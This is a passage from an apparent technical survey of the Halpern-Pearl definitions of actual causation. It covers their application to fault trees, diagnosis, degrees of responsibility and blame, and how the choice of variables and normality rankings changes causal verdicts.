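The proof turns a witness for the group into a witness for one member. Suppose that X1, X2 and X3 are jointly a cause under the 2015 definition, with some set W held at its actual values. To show that X1 = x1 is a cause under the older definitions, we add X2 and X3 to the contingency set and hold them at their *changed* values, which the older definitions permit. Changing X1 as well then makes the outcome disappear, as it did for the group, so the necessity clause is satisfied.

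Sufficiency requires the outcome to return when X1 is restored to its actual value. If it didn't, changing only X2 and X3, with X1 and the variables in W at their actual values, would make the outcome disappear. X2 and X3 would then pass AC2(aᵐ) without X1, so the original group would not have been minimal. The other checks in the 2001 and 2005 clauses also hold, because any failure would supply a witness for a smaller group. With F = A OR B, for example, the joint witness sets both releases to 0. Holding B at 0 and treating A as the suspect gives the witness that the 2001 and 2005 definitions require for team A.

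The converse of the theorem is false. The position of switch A is a cause of the lamp being on under the older definitions, but is not part of any cause under the new one. Similarly, the two scanner readings in Halpern's 2008 election example are together a cause under the 2005 definition, but neither is part of a cause under the 2015 definition. This is because voter A's vote wins the election whatever the scanners record, and changing that vote alone would lose it.

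Given the theorem, one might treat "part of a cause" as the everyday notion of a cause, and *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* reports that Halpern later suggested treating the two terms as synonyms. Doing so brings back some of the verdicts he wanted to avoid. He discusses an example from Clark Glymour and colleagues in which five ranch hands vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice stands. If the last four agree and the first differs, the first hand's choice stands. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so all five go.

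Only the first hand's vote is a cause by itself under the 2015 definition. If the second hand had voted to stay, the last four would have agreed, and the first hand's vote to go would have decided the outcome. But if the second hand switches to staying and the third switches to going, the majority rule applies and everyone stays, three votes to two. Neither switch is enough alone, so the two actual votes are a joint cause of the round-up, and the third hand's vote against going is part of that cause. If the model also records which rule decided the outcome, the second hand's vote becomes a cause by itself and the third hand's vote is no longer part of a cause. An analyst who reports every part of a cause as a cause should look for such cases, particularly where a system combines its inputs by complicated rules.

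### The lamp and the election again

Under the 2015 definition, A = 1 is no longer a cause of the lamp being on. B and C stay at −1 whether or not an analyst freezes them, so they match and the lamp stays on wherever A is set. Moving either B or C to 0 would turn the lamp off, so B = −1 and C = −1 are both but-for causes. Moving B to 1 instead would leave the lamp on, because B would then match A.

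In Halpern's second story about the same lamp, it comes on when at least one of the three positions is empty. The equation for the lamp is the same, since three switches leave a position empty exactly when at least two match. But now it seems reasonable to call A = 1 a cause. Position 0 was the empty one, and moving A to 0 would have filled it. The lamp would have stayed on only because position 1 would have become empty instead.

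Reaching that verdict under the 2015 definition requires the model to have a variable for each position that is 1 when the position is empty. If we hold the variable for position 1 at its actual value of 0 and move A to 0, the lamp goes off. Halpern writes that the definition requires "some variable whose value in the real world demonstrates the causality". An investigator therefore has to find the needed circumstance in what actually happened, whereas the older definitions allowed it to be hypothetical.

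In the election, Adams loses only if at least eight of his voters switch to other candidates. If seven switch, he still has 10 votes and nobody else can have more than 9. If eight switch to Baker, Adams loses by 9 to 10. Each of the 24,310 possible groups of eight Adams voters is therefore a joint cause of his victory. Halpern's paper gives the group size as ten, but eight is enough, and AC3 rules out anything larger. Each of the 17 Adams voters is part of a cause, but Baker's two voters are not, and having Clark on the ballot makes no difference.

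Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, get the same results without banning values that never occurred. They require instead that the suspected cause and the contingency set together contain nothing superfluous. The lamp's A = 1 fails this test because any change to B or C that could make A matter involves a switch that could have turned the lamp off by itself. The requirement also excludes Baker's voters, because the eight Adams voters who are imagined switching to Clark could have defeated Adams by themselves if they had switched to Baker. Under this definition, each of two simultaneous faulty updates is individually a cause, as most people would say.

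### Verdicts still in dispute

Lee and Bareinboim's main objection to the 2015 definition concerns switches that redirect a process without affecting its result. A switch S sends current through one of two circuits, so that C1 = S and C2 = NOT S, and a light Y is on if either circuit is live. With S = 1, the first circuit is live. The light would also have been on with S = 0, so the switch position does not seem to be a cause of its being on. But if we hold C2 at its actual value of 0 and change S to 0, neither circuit is live and the light goes off, so the 2015 definition counts S = 1 as a cause.

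Lee and Bareinboim solve this by restricting W to variables that would not change if the suspected cause did. C2 would change, so an analyst cannot hold it fixed. However, the switch has the same equations as a version of the earlier two-updates story in which team B watches the release channel and holds back its update if team A releases one. In that version, the 2015 definition gives the answer most people want, because holding team B's release at its actual value of 0 shows that team A's release caused the outage. Lee and Bareinboim accept that their definition rejects team A's release as a cause in this model. They recover it as a cause by having the outcome record whose update crashed the service, or by treating team B's decision to hold back as a voluntary act that the analyst may hold fixed. No definition based only on the equations can count team A's release as a cause without also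 counting the switch position, so this objection is at least partly about how to model the two cases.

Rosenberg and Glymour object that the definition sometimes yields too few causes. A gang leader orders his obedient followers to join him in a murder, and they all shoot the victim at once, each shot being enough to kill. For one follower, the equations are Y = X and Z = X OR Y, where X is the leader's act, Y the follower's and Z the death. The leader's act is a but-for cause, because without it nobody shoots. The follower's act is not a cause, because the leader's shot would kill the victim anyway. It isn't part of a cause either, because a cause must be minimal and the leader's act satisfies the definition by itself. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result "morally intolerable" and say that any theory with this consequence should be rejected unless someone can explain why responsibility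 does not require causation.

But they accept the same verdict for machines. If a component X is stuck at 1 and forces Y and Z to 1, engineers would replace X and call it the root cause. The older definitions also count Y = 1 as a cause, because an analyst may hold X at 0 while Y stays at 1. The shorter list of causes may be more useful for deciding what to repair, though deciding who should answer for a failure may require the longer one.

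Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one, and thinks the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* agrees that the 2015 version improves on the other two, but notes that Halpern's case for it rests on how well it matches intuitions about examples. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), which reviews four versions of AC2, calls Halpern and Pearl's work the most influential account of actual causation and says the cycle of proposals and counterexamples continues.

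## Redundant components, fault trees and degrees of responsibility

Critical systems have redundant components, so a system failure often involves several component failures. Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, P1 and P2, either of which can keep it cool, and a controller, K, without which neither pump delivers coolant. Cooling stops if both pumps fail or if the controller fails. After an accident, inspectors find that all three components have failed. None of these failures is a but-for cause, because the plant would still have lost cooling if only one of the three had worked.

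Engineers often describe such systems with a fault tree. The system's failure is at the top, and AND and OR gates connect it to the failures of individual components, called basic events, at the bottom. The output of an AND gate fails if all its inputs fail, and the output of an OR gate fails if at least one does. With 1 standing for "failed", the plant's tree is

N = P1 AND P2, and L = N OR K,

where N means that neither pump works and L means that the plant has lost cooling.

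A cut set is a set of component failures sufficient to make the system fail. It is minimal if no smaller part of it would be sufficient. The plant has two minimal cut sets, {P1, P2} and {K}. The controller is a single point of failure because {K} contains only its failure.

Engineers in aerospace, nuclear power and cybersecurity use fault trees mostly to identify possible failures in advance. In *Actual causality in fault trees*, Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026) use them to find the causes of a failure that has already happened. They turn the tree into a causal model by making every event an endogenous variable and every gate an equation. The context specifies which components failed.

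### Cut sets and causes

To find the causes under the 2015 definition, an analyst can suppose that some of the failed components had worked and recompute the tree.

| Components that work after all | N | K | L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1 or P2 alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| K alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P1 and P2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P1 and K | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| P2 and K | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| All three | 0 | 0 | **0** |

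Among the components, the causes are therefore {P1, K} and {P2, K}. The set of all three is not a cause because it is not minimal. Neither cut set is a cause, since repairing both pumps leaves the controller broken, and repairing only the controller leaves no working pump.

A cut set is enough to produce the failure, whereas a cause under the 2015 definition is a minimal set of failures whose reversal would have prevented it. Preventing the failure requires breaking every minimal cut set that occurred, so each cause contains at least one member of each set. In this example, each cause consists of the controller and one of the pumps. *From Checking to Inference* (2020), which treats the search for causes as an optimisation problem, classes cut sets as sufficient causes because computing them does not involve asking what would have happened otherwise.

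The minimal cut sets that occurred and the causes still involve the same components. If a failed component belongs to one of these cut sets, repairing it and every failed component outside the set breaks that cut set. It also breaks all the others, because each has a member outside this one. Some of the repairs may be unnecessary and can be dropped, but the original component has to stay because no other repair breaks its cut set. It is therefore part of a cause. An investigator can use the cut sets to identify which components were involved, but needs the causes to decide what to repair.

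### Why nothing has to be held fixed

The table leaves every variable except the repaired components to its own equation. In general, the 2015 definition also lets an analyst hold other variables at their actual values, but in a tree with only AND and OR gates this never helps. Caltais and colleagues prove it from the fact that an extra failure in such a tree can never make anything else work:

1. A cause of the system's failure contains only failures, because changing a component from working to failed cannot prevent anything. Testing a cause therefore means changing some 1s to 0s.
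2. After that change, every other variable either keeps its actual value or drops from 1 to 0.
3. Holding a variable at its actual value can therefore make only one difference, which is to keep it at 1 when it would have dropped to 0.
4. An extra 1 can keep the system's failure going but cannot stop it. So if the failure disappears with some variables held fixed, it also disappears with none held fixed.

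For example, if P1 and K had worked, the plant would have kept its cooling. But if the analyst holds N at its actual value of 1, the plant would still have lost cooling.

The argument fails once an equation contains NOT. In the story of the two updates, CB = B AND NOT CA. Removing team A's release raises CB from 0 to 1, so holding CB at 0 blocks a failure that would otherwise have occurred. Physical equipment can have the same structure. Suppose two motors on one circuit breaker both have short circuits, and the first trips the breaker before the second can. The second would have tripped it if the first motor had not had a short circuit. To show that the first short circuit caused the power cut, an analyst has to hold fixed the fact that the second did not trip the breaker.

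Modelling standby equipment also requires a NOT, because the equipment runs only when the main equipment does not. If a standby pump is ready to take over, whether the plant stays cool depends on the main pump only when the analyst holds the standby pump at its actual value, "not running".

An engineer could leave out the order of events and draw the breaker's fault tree as a single OR gate with two short circuits below it. The two short circuits would then be a joint cause. This tree is the better guide to repair, since fixing only the first motor would leave the second to trip the breaker, but the model with the NOT gate better describes what happened that day.

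### The older definitions on a fault tree

Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, each of the three failures at the plant is a cause by itself. To show this for P1, the analyst supposes that K works. Cooling then depends on P1, because P2 has failed.

Caltais and colleagues work out which events count as causes in any tree of this kind. Under the 2001 version of the definition, an event is a cause only if there is a path from it to the top of the tree on which every event has failed and no AND gate and OR gate share an input. The analyst sets the other inputs of each OR gate on the path to "working" and the other inputs of each AND gate to "failed", so that only the suspected event decides the outcome. An input shared by both kinds of gate would have to be working and failed at once. This restriction seldom matters in practice, since only 10 of the 54 real fault trees in a benchmark have any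 paths that break it.

The 2005 version also requires that the system still fail when the analyst sets the other inputs of the OR gates to "working" and changes nothing else.

Under both older versions, the verdict can depend on how an engineer draws the tree. The plant's tree could instead have one branch for each cooling loop. Loop 1 fails if P1 or K fails, loop 2 fails if P2 or K fails, and the plant loses cooling if both loops fail. This tree has the same minimal cut sets, so the two trees are equivalent in an ordinary fault-tree analysis. Suppose that P1 and K have failed but P2 still works.

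| Is the failure of P1 a cause? | Tree with N | Tree with two loops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | No | Yes |
| 2005 | No | No |
| 2015 | No | No |

In the first tree, N is 0 because P2 works, so the path from P1 to the top includes an event that did not occur. In the second, K has caused both loops to fail, and the path from P1 through loop 1 contains only failures. Caltais and colleagues demonstrate this with the "fish doorbell" at a lock in Utrecht, which has the same logic. The lock stays shut to migrating fish if the electricity fails, or if neither the public nor the lock operator responds to fish on an underwater camera.

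They regard this sensitivity as a feature, because a gate in the tree stands for a real event, such as the loss of a cooling loop, and that event might have a cause the engineer left out. But the sensitivity can also lead to verdicts that are hard to defend. They show that under the 2001 and 2005 versions, a component that belongs to no minimal cut set can still be a cause. Suppose a machine stops if a relay trips, or if its power supply and its fan both fail, and the relay trips exactly when the power supply fails. The fan can never make a difference. Yet if the power supply and the fan both fail, the fan's failure is a cause under both older versions, because they let an analyst suppose that the relay did not trip. Under the 2015 version, which components are causes depends only on the tree's overall logic, and the fan is not part of any cause.

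Caltais and colleagues also conclude that in fault trees, every cause under the 2005 version is a single event. Their argument works for component failures but not for events higher in the tree. In Halpern's 2008 election example, all the equations use only AND and OR, but the two scanner readings are a cause only as a pair. The proof treats intermediate events as components, which removes their dependence on the events below them. In the election example, that dependence is why neither reading is a cause by itself.

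Their results connect cut sets to causes in two ways:

- If the components that failed are exactly one minimal cut set, each failure is a cause by itself under all three versions.
- If more components failed, every member of every minimal cut set that occurred is a cause under the 2001 and 2005 versions. The converse holds when no event feeds more than one gate, and also when the tree is simply a list of its minimal cut sets under one OR gate.

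They add that a set of failures is a minimal cut set exactly when it brings the system down and every resulting cause under the 2015 definition is a single event. Each failure in the set must also be a cause. If P1 and K fail, for example, the only cause among the components is K, a single event, but {P1, K} is not a minimal cut set.

### Checking a cause and finding all of them

Under the 2015 version, the analyst checks a proposed set of components by supposing that the whole set had worked and recomputing the tree, then leaving out one member at a time to see whether the rest would have been enough. Caltais and colleagues show that this takes time that grows at most with the square of the tree's size. Under the older versions, the analyst has to find a suitable path, and the number of paths can grow exponentially. They prove that checking is NP-complete under both older versions, which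 means that no known method is fast in every case.

Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, had already shown that causes under the 2015 definition are easy to check in any model without NOT. They also give a quick way to find one cause, which is to start with all the failures and discard them one at a time, as long as reversing the rest would still prevent the outcome. At the plant, one can discard P1, because reversing P2 and K is enough to prevent the outcome. Neither P2 nor K can then be discarded, so {P2, K} is a cause. Discarding P2 first gives {P1, K} instead. But they prove that deciding whether a particular failure is part of *any* cause is NP-complete, because that may require searching through many possible groups of failures.

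Caltais and colleagues list every cause under the 2015 definition by removing the parts of the fault tree that did not fail, swapping the AND and OR gates, and finding the minimal cut sets of the result. For the plant, this gives (P1 OR P2) AND K, whose minimal cut sets are {P1, K} and {P2, K}. Engineers can therefore use their existing methods for finding cut sets, although these can take exponential time in the worst case.

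For the 2001 version, the paper gives an algorithm that works down from the top of the tree and keeps track of pairs of AND and OR gates that share an input. It is fast when there are few such pairs. For the 2005 version, the paper gives no method much better than trying every path. It does not test how well either approach works on large trees.

### Diagnosis before inspection

So far the inspectors have known which components failed, but often they know at first only that the plant has lost cooling. Consistency-based diagnosis, which the computer scientist Ray Reiter proposed in 1987, starts from such an observation. The model describes only how each component behaves when it works. Assuming that every component works then contradicts the observed loss of cooling. A diagnosis is a set of components such that the contradiction disappears if we stop assuming they work.

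At the plant, dropping the assumption that K works removes the contradiction. Dropping only the assumption that P1 works is not enough, because P2 would still have cooled the plant. The minimal diagnoses are {K} and {P1, P2}, the same as the minimal cut sets.

Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, recasts this as a problem of actual causation. He starts with every component marked as normal, treats the contradiction as the outcome to explain, and intervenes by marking components as abnormal. He states that a component is a cause exactly when it belongs to a minimal diagnosis, and that the other members of the diagnosis are its contingency set. P1 is then a cause with the contingency set {P2}. The analyst has to mark P2 as abnormal too, so the variables in the contingency set take changed values, as in the older Halpern-Pearl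 definitions.

*From Checking to Inference* describes diagnoses, like cut sets, as sufficient causes rather than actual causes. This is compatible with Bertossi's view because the two concern different outcomes. In Bertossi's version, the assumption that K works causes the contradiction. A broken K would be enough to explain the loss of cooling, but a diagnosis doesn't establish that K is broken, or that repairing it would have saved the plant. If all three components failed, repairing K alone would not have saved it.

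Methods for finding diagnoses are still useful for finding causes. Many start from conflicts, which are sets of components that cannot all be working given what the inspectors have observed. The plant's minimal conflicts are {P1, K} and {P2, K}, which are also the causes under the 2015 definition once the inspectors find that everything has failed. Bertossi reports that he and a colleague used a similar connection to obtain algorithms for finding the causes of a database's answers.

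### Degrees of responsibility

Under the 2001 definition, each voter is a cause of the victory when a candidate wins an election 11–0, and so is each of the winner's voters when the result is 6–5. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) distinguish the two cases by defining an event's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values have to change before the outcome depends on the event. An event that is not a cause has degree 0. In the 6–5 election, k is 0 and each winning voter has degree 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters have to switch first, so k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6.

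Halpern's 2016 book gives a formula suited to the 2015 definition, which Alechina and colleagues restate. If X = x is part of a cause, its degree of responsibility is 1/k, where k is the smallest possible value of

(number of variables held fixed) + (number of events in the cause),

taken over every cause that includes X = x and every witness for it. Otherwise the degree is 0. The result for the 11–0 election is again 1/6, because any six voters are a joint cause of the victory.

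In a tree of AND and OR gates, no variables have to be held fixed, so a component's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest cause that includes it.

| Failed components | P1 | P2 | K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| P1, P2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| P1, K | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| P1, P2, K | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The 2004 formula also gives 1/2 for each component when all three have failed. In the third row, it can give P1 a degree of 1/3 if the model leaves out N and the analyst uses the 2001 definition. The analyst then makes two changes, supposing that P2 failed and that K worked. The working pump has the same role here as the unfired gun in the prisoner example.

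The formulas also differ on the two updates. Holding CB at its actual value of 0 is enough to make the outage depend on team A's release. This changes no values, so the 2004 formula gives team A's release degree 1. The later formula also counts the variable held fixed and gives 1/2. Chockler and Halpern give both numbers for the equivalent case of Suzy's throw, 1/2 in their introduction and 1 in their worked example when the model records whose rock hit the bottle.

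*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports research showing that the measure matches how people assign responsibility, at least qualitatively. At the plant, a degree of 1/2 means that at least two failures, including this one, would have had to be absent to prevent the outcome. The degree is therefore a rough guide to where to look first, but it doesn't measure how badly a component performed. For example, the controller has degree 1 if it fails alone and 1/2 if both pumps fail too, although its own fault is the same.

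When each person is responsible for several components, their degree of responsibility depends on which components they have. Alechina and colleagues study plans in which a team divides up the tasks. They give each agent the largest value of m/k over all causes and witnesses, where m is the number of events in the cause that the agent controls. Suppose all three components at the plant failed because nobody maintained them. A contractor in charge of P1 and K has degree 2/2 = 1, since maintaining both would have prevented the accident. A contractor in charge of both pumps has degree 1/2, because no cause contains both pump failures.

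### Blame

Responsibility depends on what actually happened, including facts that nobody knew at the time. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility. This is the average degree of responsibility across the possible situations, weighted by the probability the agent gives each one.

In one example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle has live bullets, the others have blanks, and none of the marksmen knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10.

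Suppose a technician switches off P1 for maintenance. She is sure the controller works and thinks there is a 5% chance that P2 has failed. Her act will stop the cooling only if P2 has failed, so her degree of blame is 0.05, whatever inspectors find later. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may care more about what someone *should* have known. If the maintenance log showed that P2 was broken, the appropriate probability of P2 having failed would be close to 1.

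Degree of blame can also reflect the investigators' uncertainty. In an example from Alechina and colleagues, a road project misses its deadline. One contractor failed to do two tasks, the first of which had to be finished before a second contractor could lay cables. Nobody knows whether the second contractor would have turned up. If it would have, its degree of responsibility is 0. If not, the three missing tasks jointly caused the delay, and its degree of responsibility is 1/3. If investigators think there is a 30% chance that it would have stayed away, its degree of blame is 0.1. If they instead presume that contractors intend to do their work unless there is evidence otherwise, its degree of blame is 0.

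Neither measure amounts to moral responsibility. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, later added a utility function representing how good or bad the agent considers each outcome.

### Two polluters

Halpern's pollution example, in which one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant and the other 60, shows that these numbers are far from enough to settle liability. The verdict under the 2015 definition depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill the fish.

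| Amount that kills the fish | Cause of the deaths | Responsibility of the larger polluter | Responsibility of the smaller polluter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 kg | Each company separately | 1 | 1 |
| 80 kg | The larger polluter only | 1 | 0 |
| 50 kg | The two companies jointly | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each company dumps the same amount in all three rows, so if a court divided the damages in proportion to the amount dumped, the company that dumped more would always pay 5/8 and the other 3/8. The degrees of responsibility never match that division, and in the first row they add up to 2. Oddly, both companies also have a lower degree of responsibility if 50 kilograms is enough to kill the fish than if it takes 120. This makes sense if the degree reflects how many things would have had to change, but not if it is used to set damages.

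The 80-kilogram case is the hardest. Halpern says the law would typically treat the smaller polluter as a contributing cause, and suggests that degree of blame may handle the case better. Suppose the smaller company thought the larger one was equally likely to dump 0, 50 or 100 kilograms. Its 60 kilograms would make the difference only if the larger company dumped 50, so its degree of blame is 1/3, even though it turned out not to be a cause. Degree of blame may be a reasonable basis for penalising reckless dumping, but it is less suitable for setting compensation, because the amount would depend on what the company believed about its neighbour.

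### Sufficient causes and the NESS test

Another approach is to ask which events were enough for the outcome. Halpern's 2016 book defines a sufficient cause as a group of events that occurred and guarantees the outcome in every context. At least one of the events must be part of an actual cause, and the group must contain no unnecessary events. At the plant, the sufficient causes among the components are {K} and {P1, P2}, the minimal cut sets that occurred.

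The legal NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") uses a similar idea. All three component failures pass it, which avoids the but-for test's result that none of them mattered.

The two updates are a harder case for the NESS test. On a simple reading, team B's release passes the test because it was enough to bring the service down whatever team A did, even though team B's update never crashed anything. Halpern's definition of a sufficient cause excludes the release because it isn't part of any actual cause. A lawyer using the NESS test would need another way to require that the process leading from the release to the outage was actually completed.

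In the river example, the test can count the smaller company's discharge as a cause of the fish dying, which Halpern says is usually the desired result in law. If it takes 80 kilograms to kill the fish, the smaller company's 60 kilograms and 20 of the larger company's 100 are together just enough, and the 20 would not have been enough without the 60. This reasoning requires the court to treat part of the larger company's discharge as a separate event.

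## How the choice of variables and of what counts as normal changes the verdict

The investigator chooses the variables in the model, and that choice determines whether 20 of the larger company's 100 kilograms can count as an event. In 2008 Halpern wrote that disagreements about causes are often disagreements about the model. He thinks the formalism helps people state such a disagreement clearly, but it gives them no way to settle it. Rosenberg and Glymour list the subjectivity of building models among the difficulties for his theory. If two investigators can model the same outage differently and blame different teams, a precise definition may not help much.

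### Swapping one variable for another

Halpern retells a simplified version of an example that the philosopher Ned Hall gave in 2007. Two separate processes have the equations B = A and E = D, and all four variables are 1. D = 1 causes E = 1 but does not affect B. If we replace A with a variable X, which is 1 if A and D have the same value and 0 otherwise, the equation for B becomes "B = 1 if X = D, and 0 otherwise", because A is 1 exactly when X and D are equal. In this model, D = 1 is a but-for cause of B = 1. Hall called the result "plainly silly", and thought it no less silly if causal claims hold only relative to a model.

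Halpern replies that the second model describes a different system. Suppose pollsters record how two people will vote. If they ask each person separately, the first model is right. But if they ask one person, and learn from a friend only whether the two agree, the first person's answer affects what they record for the second. Similarly, some storage systems rebuild a lost block of data from another block and a record of whether the two matched, so an error in the surviving block causes an error in the rebuilt one.

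An engineer can tell Hall's two models apart by setting D to 0 and changing nothing else. B stays at 1 in the first model and drops to 0 in the second. At most one of these predictions is right for a given system, so the engineer isn't free to choose between the models.

### Adding variables for the mechanism

Halpern calls one model a conservative extension of another if it adds variables without changing how the original ones respond to interventions on one another. Experiments on the original variables therefore cannot distinguish the two models, but the verdict on what caused an outcome can still differ between them.

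Halpern shows this with a forest fire. Lightning strikes (L = 1), an arsonist drops a lit match (MD = 1), and either would have been enough, so FF = L OR MD. Under the 2015 definition, the lightning and the match are a joint cause. A reviewer of his paper suggested adding three variables for how the fire started:

- LA = L AND NOT MD (lightning alone)
- MA = MD AND NOT L (the match alone)
- LM = L AND MD (both together)

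The equation for the fire becomes FF = LA OR MA OR LM. In the actual fire, LM is 1 and the other two are 0. If we hold MA at 0 and set L to 0, LM becomes 0, LA stays at 0, and the forest does not burn. The lightning is therefore a cause by itself, and by the same reasoning so is the match.

An investigator could instead add only MA, so that FF = L OR MA. The lightning is still a cause, but the match no longer makes a difference and isn't part of a cause.

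| Variables added | Verdict under the 2015 definition |
| --- | --- |
| None | The lightning and the match jointly |
| LA, MA and LM | The lightning and the match, each separately |
| MA only | The lightning only |
| LA only | The match only |

Halpern regards this dependence on the choice of variables as a feature. Including all three variables suggests that we care about how the fire started, since without the lightning the forest would still have burned, but by a different mechanism. Including only MA suggests that we care only about whether the fire was due to the lightning.

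This reply is less reassuring when the people who build the model have a stake in the verdict. Suppose the two faulty updates crash the service at the same instant. Team B could clear itself by adding a variable for "team B's update alone crashed the service" and leaving out the matching variable for team A. Nothing in team B's model would be false. A reviewer can guard against this by asking for the missing variable.

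A modeller who adds a variable also assumes that someone could intervene on it. Halpern discusses a selector that passes on input A if S = 0 and input B if S = 1, so that C = (A AND NOT S) OR (B AND S). When all three inputs are 1, the 2005 definition counts A = 1 as a cause of the output, although the selector is passing on only B. If the model includes a variable D = A AND NOT S for the unused route, A = 1 no longer counts as a cause. Setting D to 0 when A = 1 and S = 0 could represent a faulty connection on that side of the selector. There is less reason to add a variable if nobody can say what fault or change an intervention on it would represent.

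The five ranch hands' vote, which Clark Glymour and colleagues put forward as a counterexample in 2010, raises the same issue. Under the 2005 definition all five votes are causes of going on the round-up, including the three votes to stay. Halpern replies that the model should record which rule decided the outcome, and then only the first two votes are causes. But he also shows that one can describe the voting procedure differently. The hands go if either of these holds:

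- The first hand votes to go, unless the second votes to stay and exactly one of the other three votes to go.
- The first hand votes to stay, the second votes to go, and exactly two of the other three vote to go.

This gives the same result as the original rules for every combination of votes. Yet if the model has a variable for each of these two conditions, all five votes are again causes under the 2005 definition, and the third hand's vote to stay is again part of a cause under the 2015 definition. Investigators of software failures have less freedom in choosing variables than someone analysing the ranch vote, because the source code shows which conditions the program checks.

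### The railway switch

An engineer flips a switch (F = 1), which sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, so the train arrives either way. Halpern compares three ways of modelling the tracks.

| Variables for the tracks | The train arrives if | 2001 and 2005 | 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T: which track it takes | T has either value | Not a cause | Not a cause |
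| LB, RB: whether each track is blocked | The track it takes is clear | Cause | Not a cause by itself |
| LT, RT: whether it travels on each track | LT OR RT | Cause | Cause |

In the second model, the older definitions let an analyst suppose that the left-hand track was blocked, in which case the train's arrival depends on the flip. The 2015 definition doesn't allow that supposition because the track was clear. It still counts the flip as part of a cause, together with the left-hand track being clear. If the engineer had left the switch alone and the left-hand track had been blocked, the train would not have arrived, but neither change alone would have prevented its arrival.

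The third model has the same equations as the earlier switch with two circuits, so the flip counts as a cause for the same reason. In the witness, the train fails to take the left-hand track although the switch is set to the left, and Halpern answers that this is less normal than what happened.

### The first antidote

Normality came into the definition because of a story that Hitchcock adapted from Eric Hiddleston. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard, who does not know this, adds an antidote, and the victim survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive.

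Let A be 1 if the assassin adds no poison, B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and V be 1 if the victim survives. Then V = A OR B, which is the forest-fire equation with different labels. Halpern points out that a definition based only on the equations must treat the two stories alike. The older definitions count the antidote as a cause because they allow an analyst to suppose that the assassin added the poison. Under the 2015 definition, the antidote and the absence of poison are a joint cause. Halpern finds this fairly reasonable, though he says intuitions may differ.

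An extra variable can solve the problem. Let N be 1 if the antidote neutralises some poison, so that N = B AND NOT A, and V = A OR N. N is actually 0, and with N in the model the antidote is not a cause under any version of the definition. Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer have used this example and others to argue that the definition does not need normality. Halpern disagrees, partly because nobody has proved that extra variables can always solve such problems.

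Halpern's 2008 paper ranks worlds by how normal they are, where a world is a complete set of values for the variables. A witness counts only if the world it describes is at least as normal as the actual one. Halpern drew on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who observed that people imagine undoing the exceptional parts of a story more readily than the routine ones. If a commuter leaves work at 5:30 as usual and heavy traffic makes her ten minutes late, people blame the traffic and not her failure to leave at 5:20.

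Halpern first considered requiring the witness to be strictly more normal than what happened. Under that requirement, no voter would be a cause of a 6–5 election victory if every way of voting were equally normal.

The 2008 ranking gives each world a number, with higher numbers for less normal worlds. In Halpern's example, coffee with nothing added has rank 0, coffee with either poison or antidote has rank 1, and coffee with both has rank 2. This ranking doesn't rule out the witness against the antidote, although Halpern says it does. The actual coffee contains only antidote and the witness's contains only poison, so both have rank 1 and the witness is allowed. Ruling it out requires a ranking in which poisoning coffee is less normal than adding an antidote.

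Halpern and Hitchcock later replaced the numbers with an ordering in which two worlds can be incomparable. A witness that is not comparable with the actual world does not count, so the modeller no longer has to decide exactly how much stranger poison is than antidote.

### A safeguard that triggers its own hazard

In the second antidote story, the assassin does poison the coffee, but only because the bodyguard has already added the antidote and the assassin wants to make him look good. The victim survives, and would also have survived if the bodyguard had done nothing. The variable N does not help this time, because the antidote did neutralise some poison.

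Engineered safeguards can have the same structure. Suppose a team turns on a rate limiter, which blocks requests when too many arrive at once. A client program reacts to the limiter by sending a burst of repeated requests large enough to bring down the service, but the limiter blocks the burst. Let R be 1 if the limiter is on, H be 1 if the client sends the burst, and U be 1 if the service stays up. Then H = R and U = R OR NOT H.

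| | R | H | U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual values | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| [R set to 0] | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| [R set to 0, H held at 1] | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the limiter counts as a cause of the service staying up under all three versions. An investigator who relied on that verdict might recommend keeping the limiter, even though on this occasion it only blocked traffic that it had itself triggered.

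The ranking can remove this witness. In the last row, the client sends its burst without a limiter to trigger it. If that is less normal than what happened, the ranking excludes the row and the limiter does not count as a cause. If the client often sends bursts anyway, the row is normal enough and the limiter does count as a cause. Halpern similarly notes that the antidote in the second story would be a cause of the victim's survival if the poisoner were a typical assassin. Both verdicts depend on what the client or the poisoner tends to do when nothing prompts them, which someone could investigate.

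Ranking possibilities by normality does not correct every wrong verdict. If both railway tracks are blocked, the older definitions count flipping the switch as a cause of the train's failure to arrive, because an analyst may suppose that the left-hand track was clear. A clear track is more normal than a blocked one, so the ranking does not rule out this witness. The 2015 definition avoids the problem without a ranking, because it does not allow an analyst to suppose that a blocked track is clear.

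### Who decides what is normal

Rosenberg and Glymour observe that Halpern uses "normal" variously to mean what we expect by default, what happens most often, what is characteristic of a thing, or what moral and legal rules require. For an engineered system, the corresponding standards of normality come from the specification, operating statistics and custom, which can conflict.

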